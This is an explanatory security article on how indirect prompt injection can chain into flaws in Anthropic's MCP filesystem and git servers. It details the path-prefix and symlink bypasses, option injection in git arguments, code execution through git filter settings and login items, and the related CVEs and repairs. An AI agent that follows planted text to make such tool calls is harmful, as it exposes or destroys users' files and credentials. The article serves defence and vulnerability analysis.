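# Exploit chains from indirect prompt injection to the compromise of local tool servers, 2025–2026

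## How can text that an AI agent reads cause actions on the user's computer?

An AI agent is a language model connected to ordinary programs that act on its requests. The model produces only text, but some of that text is structured requests, which the programs turn into actions such as saving a file, searching a folder or recording a change in a software project. Many of these programs run on the user's own computer. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers disclosed flaws in some of them that let a request containing harmful values read private files, overwrite files or run commands.

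Such bugs are old, and they often do little damage in a program that only its owner operates. They become more dangerous when an agent operates the program, because the agent also reads text that strangers wrote, such as bug reports, web pages and log files. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. If the model follows them, the attacker can influence what the local program does. An exploit chain is the sequence of steps, each enabling the next, that leads from the planted content to the harm.

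### One harmless request

Suppose a developer asks a desktop assistant to summarise an issue (a bug report or suggestion that someone posted on a software project's page) and save the summary in a folder called Notes. The assistant is the host application, the program the user runs, which connects the model to its tools. A local tool server, a program on the same computer that offers actions to an agent, saves the file.

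Host application and server communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. It spread fast. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of the protocol's software kits at over 400 million a month, four times the level at the start of the year. (Automated systems download the same packages over and over, so the number of users is far smaller.)

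The request then goes through these steps:

1. The host application starts the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over the standard input and output channels that every program has, as the Model Context Protocol documentation describes.
2. The host asks the server which tools it offers. For each tool the server returns a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which lists the arguments and the type of each. The host shows all this to the model.
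3. The host fetches the issue, usually through another tool, and adds its text to the model's input next to the developer's request.
4. The model writes the summary and then a tool call: a structured request that names a tool and supplies values for its arguments. Here the tool writes files, and the two values are a location in Notes and the text to save.
5. The host passes the call to the server, perhaps after asking the developer for permission. The server writes the file and reports back.

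The model chose the file's location in step 4 without the developer typing it, as the protocol intends. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the context. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call. In the Model Context Protocol guide to connecting a local server to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's assistant, the user approves every file operation, but the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) reports that some implementations do not support codifying such approvals.

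### Why the text of an issue can work as an instruction

Things can go wrong at step 3. The developer's request and the stranger's issue have different levels of trust, but the software joins them into one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and the same layers of the model process all of it, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains. The architecture has no mechanism that separates the request from the issue.

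Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website types part of a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input separately so that the database can never interpret the input as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that no such fix exists for language models. A model does not separate instructions from data; it predicts the next token from everything before it. He suggested treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that is tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges.

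Developers label which text comes from the user and which comes from a tool, and they train models to give the user's text priority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. One reason is that models judge who is speaking more by how the text sounds than by its label, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats building a model that provably keeps instructions and data apart as an open research problem that may have no solution.

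Models have become much harder to attack with injected text. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. For agents that operate a web browser, Anthropic measured no successful attacks across 129 scenarios. These improvements probably make many older attack texts useless, but they don't rule out attacks on local tool servers. An attacker who can post the same text under thousands of public issues needs only a few agents to follow it, and many people run older or weaker models. It seems sensible to assume that the model will sometimes follow the wrong text, and to ask what the tool server does then.

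### What a tool call leaves out

If the issue contained a sentence that led the model to save the summary somewhere else, the resulting tool call would look just like the harmless one, with the same tool name and two text arguments. It would still match the schema, which requires the location to be text. The call doesn't record whether the developer, the model or a stranger chose the values.

According to *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the MCP standard fixes the format of a call but does not enforce limits on a tool's privileges or conditions on what the argument values mean. Server developers often rely on the agent to construct safe arguments.

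The server cannot check where a value came from. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host application keeps the full conversation and a server receives only the context it needs. This protects privacy, since a weather tool does not need to see the user's emails, but it also means that the server about to write the file cannot look up what the user asked for. The host could show the user the values before sending them, as the specification recommends. That helps if the user reads them closely and can tell a bad file location from a good one.

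A server's developer has to treat every argument as untrusted input. The specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, but the protocol cannot enforce this, and in most of the flaws of 2025 and 2026 the validation was missing or wrong. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) argues that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to an older kind of software that trusts the model's output, rather than creating the vulnerability itself.

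### What a local server is able to do

A local server usually runs with the permissions of the person who started it. The Model Context Protocol guide warns users that the filesystem server can perform any file operation they could perform by hand. The user gives the server a list of allowed folders, but only the server's own code enforces that list. The operating system would let the same program open any file the user's account can access. If the server's code has a flaw, nothing else restricts it to the allowed folders unless the user or the host application has added a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends sandboxes for local servers but does not require them.

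The severity of a compromise can vary widely. In the mildest case, the server returns a private file that the user never meant to share, but the contents reach only the conversation. To steal them, the attacker also needs a way to send them out, such as a second tool that can post to the web. The most valuable targets are credentials like passwords and access keys, which developers often keep in files in their home folder. Stolen keys keep working until somebody cancels them, even if the developer has patched the server.

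Overwriting a file can destroy its contents, but some files also contain settings or commands that other programs later carry out. An attacker who can change such a file may be able to run code without calling a tool meant for that. Code execution is the worst outcome, because code that runs with the user's permissions can do all of the above.

*Security Best Practices* gives more attention to a different danger, servers that are malicious from the start or come with a malicious start-up command. In the exploit chains discussed here, the server's developers meant no harm. The server carried out a tool call, and the check that should have blocked it failed.

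### Three kinds of check

Path containment is a rule that a tool may touch only files inside specified folders. A server limited to Notes should save a summary there and refuse to open a holiday photo in Pictures. The program has to work out where a requested path leads before allowing access, because checking that the path begins with "Notes" is not enough. Two dots mean "go up one folder", so a path can start in Notes and end in Pictures. A symbolic link, which is a file system entry that points to another file or folder, can sit inside Notes and lead to the same photo. Anthropic describes a rule for the folders that users may attach to its desktop agent, in which the software checks the resolved path after following any links and dots. Folder limits in the MCP filesystem server failed at this kind of check.

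Command injection happens when a shell, the program that reads and runs typed command lines, treats input as part of a command instead of as data. For example, a tool might count the words in a file by pasting the file's name into a command line. If the file is called "salt & pepper", many shells treat the ampersand as the end of one command. The shell then runs the word count on a file called "salt" and tries to start a program called "pepper", which fails with an error because no such program exists. An attacker would put the name of a real program after the ampersand. The standard repair is to leave out the shell and pass the file name directly to the word-counting program as a single value.

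That repair does not prevent argument injection, in which a program interprets input as one of its options instead of as an ordinary value. Options on a command line usually begin with a dash. If a user asks a search tool to find the text "--version" in a folder of notes, and the tool passes those characters on unchanged, the search program may print its own version number instead of searching. This can happen even when no shell is involved and every value arrives intact, because the program cannot distinguish this search term from an option. Developers can reject values that begin with a dash, or use a marker that many programs accept as the end of the options. The git server for MCP, which manages the history of software projects, had a flaw of this type.

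Published advisories use three abbreviations to describe such flaws. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number publicly identifies one disclosed software vulnerability. CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10, and its versions can score the same flaw differently. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a public catalogue of weakness types, in which operating system command injection is CWE-78 and path traversal, or escape from a folder, is CWE-22. None of the three shows whether anyone has reached the flaw through planted text.

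### How much has somebody shown?

For that question it helps to sort the evidence into three grades.

The lowest level of evidence is a flaw found in the code. A researcher or a scanning program traces an argument through the server's source code and finds that it reaches a dangerous operation without an adequate check. The researcher may also send the server a bad value by hand, with no model involved. A successful test of this kind proves that the server is faulty, but a scanner alert is weaker evidence because another part of the code may make the value safe. Sun and colleagues compared their own system with two existing MCP security tools and found that those tools had false positive rates between 24.6% and 43.1%.

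The middle case is a flaw triggered by a direct request to the agent. The researcher types a request, the model turns it into a tool call, and the harmful effect follows. This can fail because the model may choose a different tool, refuse, or silently clean up a value that looks malicious. Sun and colleagues automated the process with a system that scanned 39,884 public repositories of MCP server code, then wrote requests and kept revising them until an agent triggered the flaw. This confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities. They call these results end-to-end, which is fair in the sense that each test runs from a request to a harmful effect. But because the agent received the text as a direct request, the tests did not require a model to depart from its user's task after reading something along the way.

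In an end-to-end demonstration, in the stricter sense, the researcher plants text in an issue, a web page or a file, gives a real agent an innocent task, and observes every step through to the harm. Finding the planted text in the model's input is not enough. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. End-to-end demonstrations are the most convincing of the three but become outdated fastest, because a chain that worked in 2025 may fail against a newer model even though the server's vulnerability remains. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran five attack scenarios against seven models in a test application and saw large differences between the models.

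Published accounts often don't separate chains that criminals have used against real victims from chains that researchers have only demonstrated. The NSA presents its examples as risks that people have "identified and/or exploited in the real world", and one of them is a demonstration by researchers. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, treats a threat as validated if someone has carried it out either in a laboratory or in production. These criteria are reasonable for a list of threats to defend against, but they don't show how many victims there have been. The lack of reported victims is also only weak evidence that there have been none. According to the NSA, many MCP implementations keep minimal logs or none, so a user whose agent followed a planted instruction might have no record of it.

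## How did the filesystem server's folder limits fail?

Anthropic released its filesystem server as a reference implementation, an example for developers writing their own MCP servers, but many people use it as it is. *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server* (Eve, 2026), a bug report by an automated security researcher, puts downloads of Anthropic's server at about 2.8 million a month. The server lets an agent read, write, move and search files. One function checks each path the model supplies against the user's list of allowed folders.

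In March 2025 Elad Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate, found two ways past that function. Beber's *EscapeRoute* explains both. CVE-2025-53110 (the prefix flaw), a mistake in comparing folder names, exposed folders whose names began with the name of an allowed folder. CVE-2025-53109 (the link flaw), a mistake in handling symbolic links, could expose any file the server had permission to open. Anthropic released fixes for both on 1 July 2025, three months after Beber reported them.

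### Two folders with similar names

Suppose Mia has given the server one folder, /home/mia/Notes. Next to it she keeps a second folder, /home/mia/Notes-private, which she has not given it.

When a tool call arrived, the server first converted the requested path to a standard form without double dots. This was correct, and it blocked the simplest way out of Notes. Then the server tested whether the text of the path started with the text "/home/mia/Notes". Here is how that test works out for four files:

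| Requested file | Starts with "/home/mia/Notes"? | Inside Notes? |
|---|---|---|
| /home/mia/Notes/todo.txt | yes | yes |
| /home/mia/Pictures/beach.jpg | no | no |
| /home/mia/Notes-private/diary.txt | yes | no |
| /home/mia/Notes.zip | yes | no |

A file is inside the folder /home/mia/Notes only if the first three names in its path are exactly "home", "mia" and "Notes". The server only checked whether the path began with the characters "/home/mia/Notes". It didn't check that the folder name ended there, so it also accepted files in /home/mia/Notes-private.

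This kind of mistake is easy to miss in testing. The server correctly allows every file inside Notes and refuses files in Pictures. Its check gives a wrong answer only when a neighbouring file or folder has a longer name that begins with "Notes".

Beber demonstrated the flaw using Claude Desktop. He asked Claude which folders it could use, then asked it to list a neighbouring folder whose name began with the allowed folder's name. The server listed the folder and then read files in it. The same check applied to writing, so an agent could have changed those files too. It could also have created neighbouring folders with such names, because the folder-creating tool relies on the same function, as shown in *create_directory*, an entry in Glama's directory of MCP servers.

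How much this exposed depended on how people named their folders. Many developers keep a folder like "shop-backup" or "shop-old" beside "shop", and an old copy of a project may well contain working passwords. But the server would not have listed /home/mia itself, because that path is too short to match, so an attacker would have had to guess the names of neighbouring folders.

### How an error handler cancelled a correct refusal

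The link flaw went further. The server's developers had written a working check for symbolic links, but the code that ran after it discarded the result.

Suppose Mia's Notes folder contains a symbolic link called summary.txt, which leads to a file of passwords elsewhere in her home folder. The agent asks to read summary.txt, and the server's function goes through these steps:

1. It compares the path of summary.txt with the allowed folder. The link itself does sit in Notes, so it passes.
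2. It asks the operating system where the path really leads, and gets back the location of the password file.
3. It compares that location with the allowed folder. The password file is outside Notes, so the function raises an "access denied" error, as it should.
4. The error sends the program into an error handler, a block of code that runs when something in the previous steps goes wrong. The developers had written this handler for new files. If an agent wants to save a file that does not exist yet, the operating system can't say where the path leads, and that also causes an error. The sensible thing to do then is to check the folder that will hold the new file.
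5. The handler does not look at which error has occurred. It takes the path of the link, finds the folder containing it, and checks that folder. The folder is Notes, which Mia has allowed.
6. The function approves the path of the link. The server opens it, and the operating system follows the link to the passwords.

A handler that ran its check only for missing files, and passed every other error on, would have kept the refusal from step 3.

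The code Beber published also shows a limit that he doesn't mention in his summary, where he describes reading and writing anywhere on disk. The handler followed links in the parent folder before checking it. If summary.txt had pointed to a folder, the agent could have listed that folder's contents, but a request for a file inside it would have failed because the file's parent was outside Notes. An attacker therefore needed a separate link for each file. This matters for an attacker who has to supply the links in advance, but is only a small nuisance for one who can create them freely.

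A symbolic link to a file that did not exist could also trigger the handler. The operating system reported a missing file, which was the error the handler was written for, and the handler approved the link because the link was in Notes. When the server wrote to the link, the operating system created the missing file at the link's target. Telling the two errors apart would not have prevented this, so the fix also had to change how the server writes.

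Beber combined the two flaws by putting the link in a neighbouring folder that passed the faulty name comparison. The link flaw could also be exploited without the faulty comparison. The CVE record in OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes it as access to unintended files through links within allowed directories.

### From a saved file to running code

The filesystem server has no tool for running programs, but operating systems keep settings files that list programs, such as backup and chat software, to start when a user logs in. If an attacker can get a new settings file into the right folder, the operating system will start whatever program is listed in it at the next login, with the user's permissions.

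Beber demonstrated this on a Mac. Claude wrote a settings file through a symbolic link, and Calculator opened when the user next logged in. Researchers often use Calculator as a harmless, visible stand-in for the program a real attacker would run.

He warns of a full system takeover, but this depends on the server running with administrator rights. For most people, the attacker would have gained control of everything in their own account, which is still serious.

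### What could planted text have done alone?

In Beber's main scenario, the attacker has a low-privilege account on the same computer. The attacker creates the folder and the link by hand, in a temporary folder, and then types requests into a Claude Desktop that runs for a more privileged user. Under the three grades of evidence, this counts as a flaw triggered by a direct request, with some manual preparation. It proves that the server was faulty and that Claude would pass the calls on. But someone who can type into another person's Claude Desktop can probably open that person's files without Claude's help. The flaws matter for indirect prompt injection only if planted text can replace both the typing and the preparation.

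An attacker could probably have exploited the prefix flaw through planted text, because they only had to control a path. The server has a tool that lists the allowed folders, so the text could have instructed the agent to look up a folder's name and try likely variations on it. The attacker would still have needed a neighbouring folder whose name started with the allowed folder's name, a model that followed the instructions, and some way to get the contents out.

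Anthropic later made the same mistake in its software kit for the TypeScript programming language, in a memory tool that lets a model keep notes in a local folder. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34451* (2026) explains that a model "steered by prompt injection" could supply a path to a neighbouring folder and read or write there. The advisory describes a possible attack and doesn't report a test, but it shows that the people handling the flaw took prompt injection seriously as a way to exploit it.

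The link flaw is harder to exploit through injected text, because someone has to create a symbolic link and the filesystem server can't. *Filesystem MCP Server* (LLLeoLi) reproduces the feature list from the server's documentation, which covers reading, writing, moving and searching files, and creating, listing and deleting folders, but not creating symbolic links. An agent may have other tools, though, and researchers later combined this server with the git server.

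It seems that a downloaded project could have supplied the link. Git, the program most developers use to copy and track software projects, stores symbolic links and normally recreates them when someone copies a project to a Mac or Linux computer. An attacker could have published a project containing a link to a place where many people keep credentials. If Mia had copied that project into Notes and asked her agent to summarise every file, the agent might have opened the link too, bringing the linked contents into the conversation without any planted instruction. Sending them to the attacker would have taken another step.

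Getting code to run would have been harder. The planted text would have had to get the agent to save a specific settings file through the link, an odd step when summarising a project. The attacker would also have had to guess the right location on Mia's computer.

Requiring Mia's approval might not have helped much, because the request would have shown the path of summary.txt in Notes, which looks fine. The text of a strange settings file might have made her suspicious, but a read request would have shown her nothing unusual.

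Beber did not test a downloaded project, and the advisories do not report a test either. The version that reads files very likely would have worked, because it follows directly from how git and the server worked. The version that runs code depends on how a particular model behaves, and there is no evidence of that for this server. Links can also arrive through synced folders, which Eve mentions in a report about a link flaw in a different server, whose developer had not replied by the time of publication. In a GitHub bug report, one user describes deliberately putting links to projects in a folder that Claude can access, to grant temporary access.

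Claude noticed something was wrong during Beber's tests. After accessing the neighbouring folder, it rechecked its list of allowed folders, saw that the folder was not on it, and commented that this might be a "security vulnerability". Beber presents this as an entertaining extra, which seems about right, since the server had already carried out the request. Claude could also see the mismatch because the folder's name was in the path, whereas a link inside Notes would have given it no such clue.

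There are no known victims. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation of the prefix flaw on 2 July 2025, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), but that was one day after the patch. The same page gives an April 2026 estimate from a statistical model, which put the chance of an attack in the following 30 days at about 0.09%. Such models learn from detected attacks, and an agent opening the wrong file on a laptop is unlikely to be detected.

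### The repair

To fix the prefix flaw, the server now accepts a path only if it is the allowed folder itself or starts with the allowed folder's path followed by a separator, which is a slash on most systems. The server refuses "/home/mia/Notes-private" because it does not start with "/home/mia/Notes/".

The new comparison also has a bug, though it errs on the safe side by refusing access. On Windows, the server mangles the double backslash at the start of shared network folder paths, so it refuses every file in such a folder, even one the user has allowed. Christian-Sidak proposed a correction in *Fix isPathWithinAllowedDirectories for UNC paths on Windows* in 2026, and another contributor then pointed out three more places in the server that damaged these paths. Comparing paths correctly on every operating system is difficult, and developers who write the comparison themselves tend to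 get some part of it wrong.

The server now follows links to find where each path really leads, then checks that location against the allowed folders. Eve confirmed that it does this for every entry in a subfolder search, not only for the folder where the search begins.

The server also writes files differently now. The current code, which Glama's *write_file* reproduces, first tries to create the file in a mode that fails if anything, including a link, already exists at that path. If something exists, the server writes the text to a temporary file with a random name, then renames that file to the requested name. Renaming replaces a link instead of writing to its target, which fixes the problem with links to missing files.

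It also closes the gap between when a program checks a path and when it uses it, during which another program can swap in a link. SEI, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, warns about this gap in its coding rules. Anthropic's software kit for Python had a flaw of this type in 2026. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34452* (2026), the kit's memory tool checked where a path led but then used the original path, so a local attacker could redirect a link in between. After repairing the filesystem server, Anthropic evidently did not find the same mistakes in its other code straight away.

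### Which version is safe, and how severe were the flaws?

The filesystem server has used two version numbering schemes, an older one with numbers like 0.6.2 and a newer one based on dates. The published sources agree that version 2025.7.1, in the newer scheme, contains the fixes. They disagree on the first safe version in the older scheme, which some give as 0.6.3 and others as 0.6.4.

The confusion over which versions are safe may have started with the project's own advisory. *Path validation bypass via colliding path prefix* (dsp-ant, 2025) lists 0.6.3 as patched but advises users to upgrade to 0.6.4. It also lists versions before 2025.3.28 as affected, which would make that March release safe, but the only patched version it names in the date-based numbering is from July. GitLab lists the March release as affected by both the link flaw (*CVE-2025-53109*, 2025) and the prefix flaw (*CVE-2025-53110*,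 2025).

| Whose figures | Prefix flaw | Link flaw | First safe version, older numbering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE records (GCVE, OSV) | 7.3 | 7.3 | 0.6.4 |
| Beber | 7.3 | 8.4 | 0.6.3 |
| GitLab | 9.6 | 9.6 | lists only 2025.7.1 as fixed |

Beber gave the 8.4 score in a post on 2 July 2025, which the vulnerability tracker Intruder quotes. Only he rates the link flaw as the more severe of the two. That seems right, since the link flaw exposed far more files and led to code execution. GitLab's 9.6 uses version 3.1 of the scoring system, while the CVE records use version 4.0. Version 4.0 has a separate field for conditions that must hold before an attack can work, such as a neighbouring folder with the right name or a link in the right place. This probably explains part of the difference in scores.

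The CVE records are also based on an attacker who works over a network and has no account on the victim's computer, whereas the attacker in Beber's demonstration used an account on that computer. The official score therefore fits an attack through planted content better than the attack he demonstrated.

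## How did the git server's arguments allow file access and code execution?

Anthropic also publishes a reference server for git. A repository is a folder that git tracks. It contains a hidden subfolder where git keeps the project's settings and its earlier versions, called commits. A branch is a named line of commits that lets people try a change without affecting the main version. The server lets an agent read a project's history, compare versions, save new ones and switch between branches.

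Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws that the security company's researchers found in 2025 by reading the server's code. The server ignored the user's choice of which repository it could work on (CVE-2025-68145). It let an agent create a repository in any folder (CVE-2025-68143). It also accepted a value meant to name a version in a way that let the value act as an option of the git program (CVE-2025-68144). An attacker could use these flaws to read, overwrite and delete files. To run code, the attacker also needed a second tool that could write files.

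### A limit without a check

Every tool in the git server takes a repository's location as an argument. When Mia sets up the server, she can limit it to one repository. Suppose she limits it to her recipe website and keeps a client's project in another repository on the same laptop.

The server opened whatever location the tool call contained without comparing it with Mia's setting. Miggo's *CVE-2025-68145* traces the mistake to the function that handles all the git tool calls, so the limit failed for every tool. The filesystem server did have a check, but it was faulty.

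With this flaw alone, an attacker could have read the client's project, including its history, into the model's context. The history can be more sensitive than the current files, because a password committed by accident remains in the older commit after someone deletes it. The attacker could also have made new commits in the project or switched it to another branch. But the flaw only gave access to existing git repositories, so the attacker couldn't have read Mia's tax returns unless she tracked them with git.

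### Turning any folder into a repository

The creation flaw removed that restriction. The tool for starting new repositories accepted any folder that the server process could access, according to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-68143* (2025). Turning a folder into a repository only adds the hidden subfolder, but the server's other tools will then work on the folder.

Cyata's example is the folder where many developers keep the keys they use to log in to other computers. Once that folder is a repository, an agent can use git to load the keys into the model's context. (Cyata's account skips a step here. Git doesn't show the contents of files that nobody has added to the repository, but the server had a tool for adding them.)

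The attacker could also remove files. When someone switches branches, git removes tracked files that the new branch lacks. Cyata's team worked out how to use this to remove a file from a folder that had never been a git project. Git keeps a copy in the hidden subfolder, so a user who knew about the copy could recover the file.

If Mia had set a repository limit, all of this also depended on the flaw in that limit, because the new repository would have been outside it.

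### A version name that acted as an option

One of the server's tools compares the current state of a project with another version. The caller specifies that version as a "target branch or commit", according to *mcp-server-git*, the server's page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages. The server passed that value to git unchanged, so git treated any value that began with a dash as an option. One of the options for comparing versions saves the result in a file the caller chooses.

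An attacker could therefore pick any file that Mia's account could write to, and git would replace its contents with the result of the comparison. Cyata notes that this result is usually empty, which left the file empty too. Cyata calls this deletion, while MITRE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) more accurately calls it overwriting. Either way, Mia loses the file's contents, and git keeps no copy of them in this case. The tool for switching branches passed values to git in the same unsafe way.

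On its own, the option flaw let an attacker destroy data but not read it. The attacker could choose which file to overwrite but usually could not control what was written to it.

The flaw was argument injection, and the official record correctly classifies it as such (CWE-88). In the code that Cyata published, the server passes each value to git through a Python library, without a shell, so an ampersand in the value would have had no special effect. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study that builds a dataset of such flaws, labels it command injection and states that an attacker could "inject arbitrary shell behavior". A developer who relied on that label might try to fix the flaw by removing shell calls, which would leave it in place.

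### Why did running code take a second tool?

Git can start other programs, and its settings determine which ones. For example, git opens the user's chosen text editor for commit messages, and Git LFS, an extension for very large files, uses settings that name a program to process each file as git stores or retrieves it. Some of these settings are in the repository's hidden `.git` folder. Anyone who can change the settings there can choose a program that git will run with the user's permissions the next time the user or an agent runs an ordinary git command in that repository.

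Limiting a tool to git is a weak restriction. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), a study of how MCP servers identify their callers, notes that even a server that runs only git commands can end up running other programs through git's "extensibility".

Anthropic's git server could create a repository and run git in it, but its flaws did not let an attacker write chosen text into the settings file, so another tool had to supply that file. In Cyata's account, this tool is either Anthropic's filesystem server or the file-writing feature of a code editor such as Cursor.

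Cyata's researchers first thought of using hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments, such as just before it saves a commit. This failed because a hook needs execute permission on Mac and Linux, and neither the filesystem server nor the editors set that permission on files they write. The researchers then found that filters, the type of setting that the extension for large files uses, don't need it. Git passes the text of the setting to a shell, which runs it.

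The attack relied on ordinary behavior of both servers. The filesystem server saved a text file in a folder where the user had allowed it to write. The git server created a repository, which was one of its advertised functions, and later ran git there. Each server's developers could have tested it thoroughly on its own without finding the problem.

The same git feature also left coding agents open to attack in 2026. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws in seven agents that could let settings in a received repository run commands. Four of the flaws had no patch at the time of publication. An attacker using these flaws doesn't need a tool that writes files, because the settings are already in the project that the victim receives. Heaton (2026), in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*,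 warns in particular about projects that arrive as a zip file or on a shared drive. Cloning a project with git is safer in this respect, because git does not copy the original repository's settings.

### Did the flaws work "on any configuration"?

Cyata writes that earlier findings needed specific configurations, while these flaws "work on any configuration out of the box". This second claim is roughly true of reading and overwriting files, but not of running code.

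Cyata says in its summary that the git server allowed code execution "when combined with the filesystem MCP server". It argues that most set-ups gave the agent some way to write files. This is probably right for code editors, where agents mostly change files. Cyata adds that some of these routes have since become more restricted. But its method would not have achieved code execution against a user who had connected only the git server to a chat assistant.

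Even the claim about files needs some qualification. The sample set-ups on the server's PyPI page differ in ways that matter here:

- The sample for Claude Desktop limits the server to one repository. This is the set-up where the limit flaw broke a promise to the user.
- The samples for the editors VS Code and Zed set no limit. The limit flaw made no difference there, because the agent could already use any repository on the computer.
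- Other samples run the server in a container, an isolated environment that contains only the folders the user shares with it. One of them shares the user's whole home folder, which protects very little. Another shares only the current project, which would have kept the login keys in Cyata's example out of reach.

Some of the news coverage left out the need for a filesystem server. Arghire's *Anthropic MCP Server Flaws Lead to Code Execution, Data Exposure* lists code execution together with reading and deleting files and describes the attack as working against any configuration. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* repeats the phrase "out of the box" but also mentions the filesystem server requirement. Techzine's *Multiple vulnerabilities found in Anthropic's Git MCP server* seems the most accurate, noting that attackers would have been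 much less interested in the flaws individually than in combination.

### What Cyata tested

Cyata writes that a malicious project description, issue or web page could trigger the flaws. Its account shows the faulty code, a tool call with arguments that the researchers chose, and a list of the steps to code execution. It doesn't describe a test in which an agent read planted text and then made the calls. That puts the evidence for the flaws in the lowest grade, or at most the middle one if the researchers had a model make the calls.

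To exploit the option flaw, planted text only has to get the model to make one tool call with one strange value. Cyata's route to code execution takes six steps across two tools, and it fails if the model stops partway or the user rejects one of the requests. An attack on the files therefore seems much more plausible than code execution.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had found no exploitation of the creation flaw or the option flaw by 18 December 2025, a day after the official records for both came out. Those records include its assessment.

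### The repairs

The developers fixed the creation flaw by deleting the tool because, according to MITRE's record, the server is meant to work only on existing repositories. Agents now need another way to get a new repository, but this is a small loss because people rarely create repositories and can do it themselves in a few seconds.

To fix the limit flaw, the server now resolves the paths of the configured and requested repositories, following any symbolic links, and refuses the call unless the requested repository is inside the configured one. OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) records that this happens before any git operation. The check runs at the start of the function that handles tool calls, so the developers did not have to add it to each tool separately. It has no effect if no limit is configured, so a user who copied the VS Code sample, which sets none, has to add one.

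The fix for the option flaw added two checks. The server first rejects any value that begins with a dash, which doesn't inconvenience users because git does not normally allow branch names that begin with one. It then uses git to check that the value names a real version in the repository. This second check blocks values that are neither options nor versions, such as file names. Without it, git's command for switching branches could accept a file name and discard any unsaved changes to that file.

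The fixes don't remove git's ability to start programs, because developers depend on it. Cyata advises users to check which servers they run together and to watch for `.git` folders outside projects.

### Which version contains the fixes, and how severe were the flaws?

The sources give three version numbers, but one of them, 2025.12.17, seems not to exist. The record for the creation flaw lists 2025.9.25, released in September 2025. The records for the other two flaws list 2025.12.17, with advice to update "when it is released", but the release list in piwheels' *mcp-server-git* goes straight from 2025.11.25 to 2025.12.18.

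The wrong version number probably arose because the developers wrote the fix on 17 December, named the coming version after that day, and released it a day later. A revision on 20 December corrected the number in GitHub's advisories, as CIRCL's *GHSA-j22h-9j4x-23w5* (2025) and GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) show. The official records were not fully updated, and OSV's page for the limit flaw contains both numbers. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* still gave 2025.12.17 in November 2026.

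Version 2025.12.18 is the first with all three fixes. The September and November releases include the fix for the creation flaw but not for the other two. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1623* (2026) lists both as still affected by the limit flaw.

The severity scores differ even more. The official records rate all three flaws as medium under version 4.0 of the scoring system. Scores under version 3.1 come from CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), Intruder's *CVE-2025-68145*, Intruder's page on the option flaw, and GitLab.

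| Flaw | First fixed release | Score, version 4.0 | Score, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation flaw (CVE-2025-68143) | 2025.9.25 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Option flaw (CVE-2025-68144) | 2025.12.18 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Limit flaw (CVE-2025-68145) | 2025.12.18 | 6.4 | 9.1 (Intruder), 8.1 (GitLab) |

Most of the gap between the columns comes from a judgement about what the flaw harms. Version 4.0 scores damage to the vulnerable program and damage to other systems separately, and gives the second less weight. The official records list no damage to the git server and put all of it under other systems. That is defensible if "the server" means only the program and not the user's files. The version 3.1 scores count the damage to the files in full, and these higher scores are more informative for Mia, whose files they are.

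The limit flaw is scored 9.1 if the victim doesn't have to do anything and 8.1 if a user has to take part. The 8.1 fits planted text better, because the user has to ask the agent to read something. Some lists show the limit flaw as more severe than the creation flaw because they use the 9.1. The creation flaw's score of 8.8 is based on a user taking part, so it makes little sense to compare the two.

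None of the three official descriptions mentions code execution.

### Later flaws in the same server

Two more ways past the server's boundaries came to light in 2026.

The first, CVE-2026-27735, was in the tool that adds files to a repository before a commit. The December repair checked the repository's location, but this tool also takes a list of files, and nothing checked that they were inside the repository. According to GCVE's *GHSA-VJQX-CFC4-9H6V* (2026), the server added files through a Python library function that accepted paths leading out of the repository. The git program rejects such paths, so version 2026.1.14 repaired the flaw by calling git instead. MITRE's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) followed on 25 February with a score of 6.4.

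GCVE's advisory warns that an attacker could steal the added files by committing them and then pushing the commits (uploading them to a shared copy of the project). The server has no tool for pushing, so the attacker would have needed another tool or could have waited for the user to push the project without noticing the extra file.

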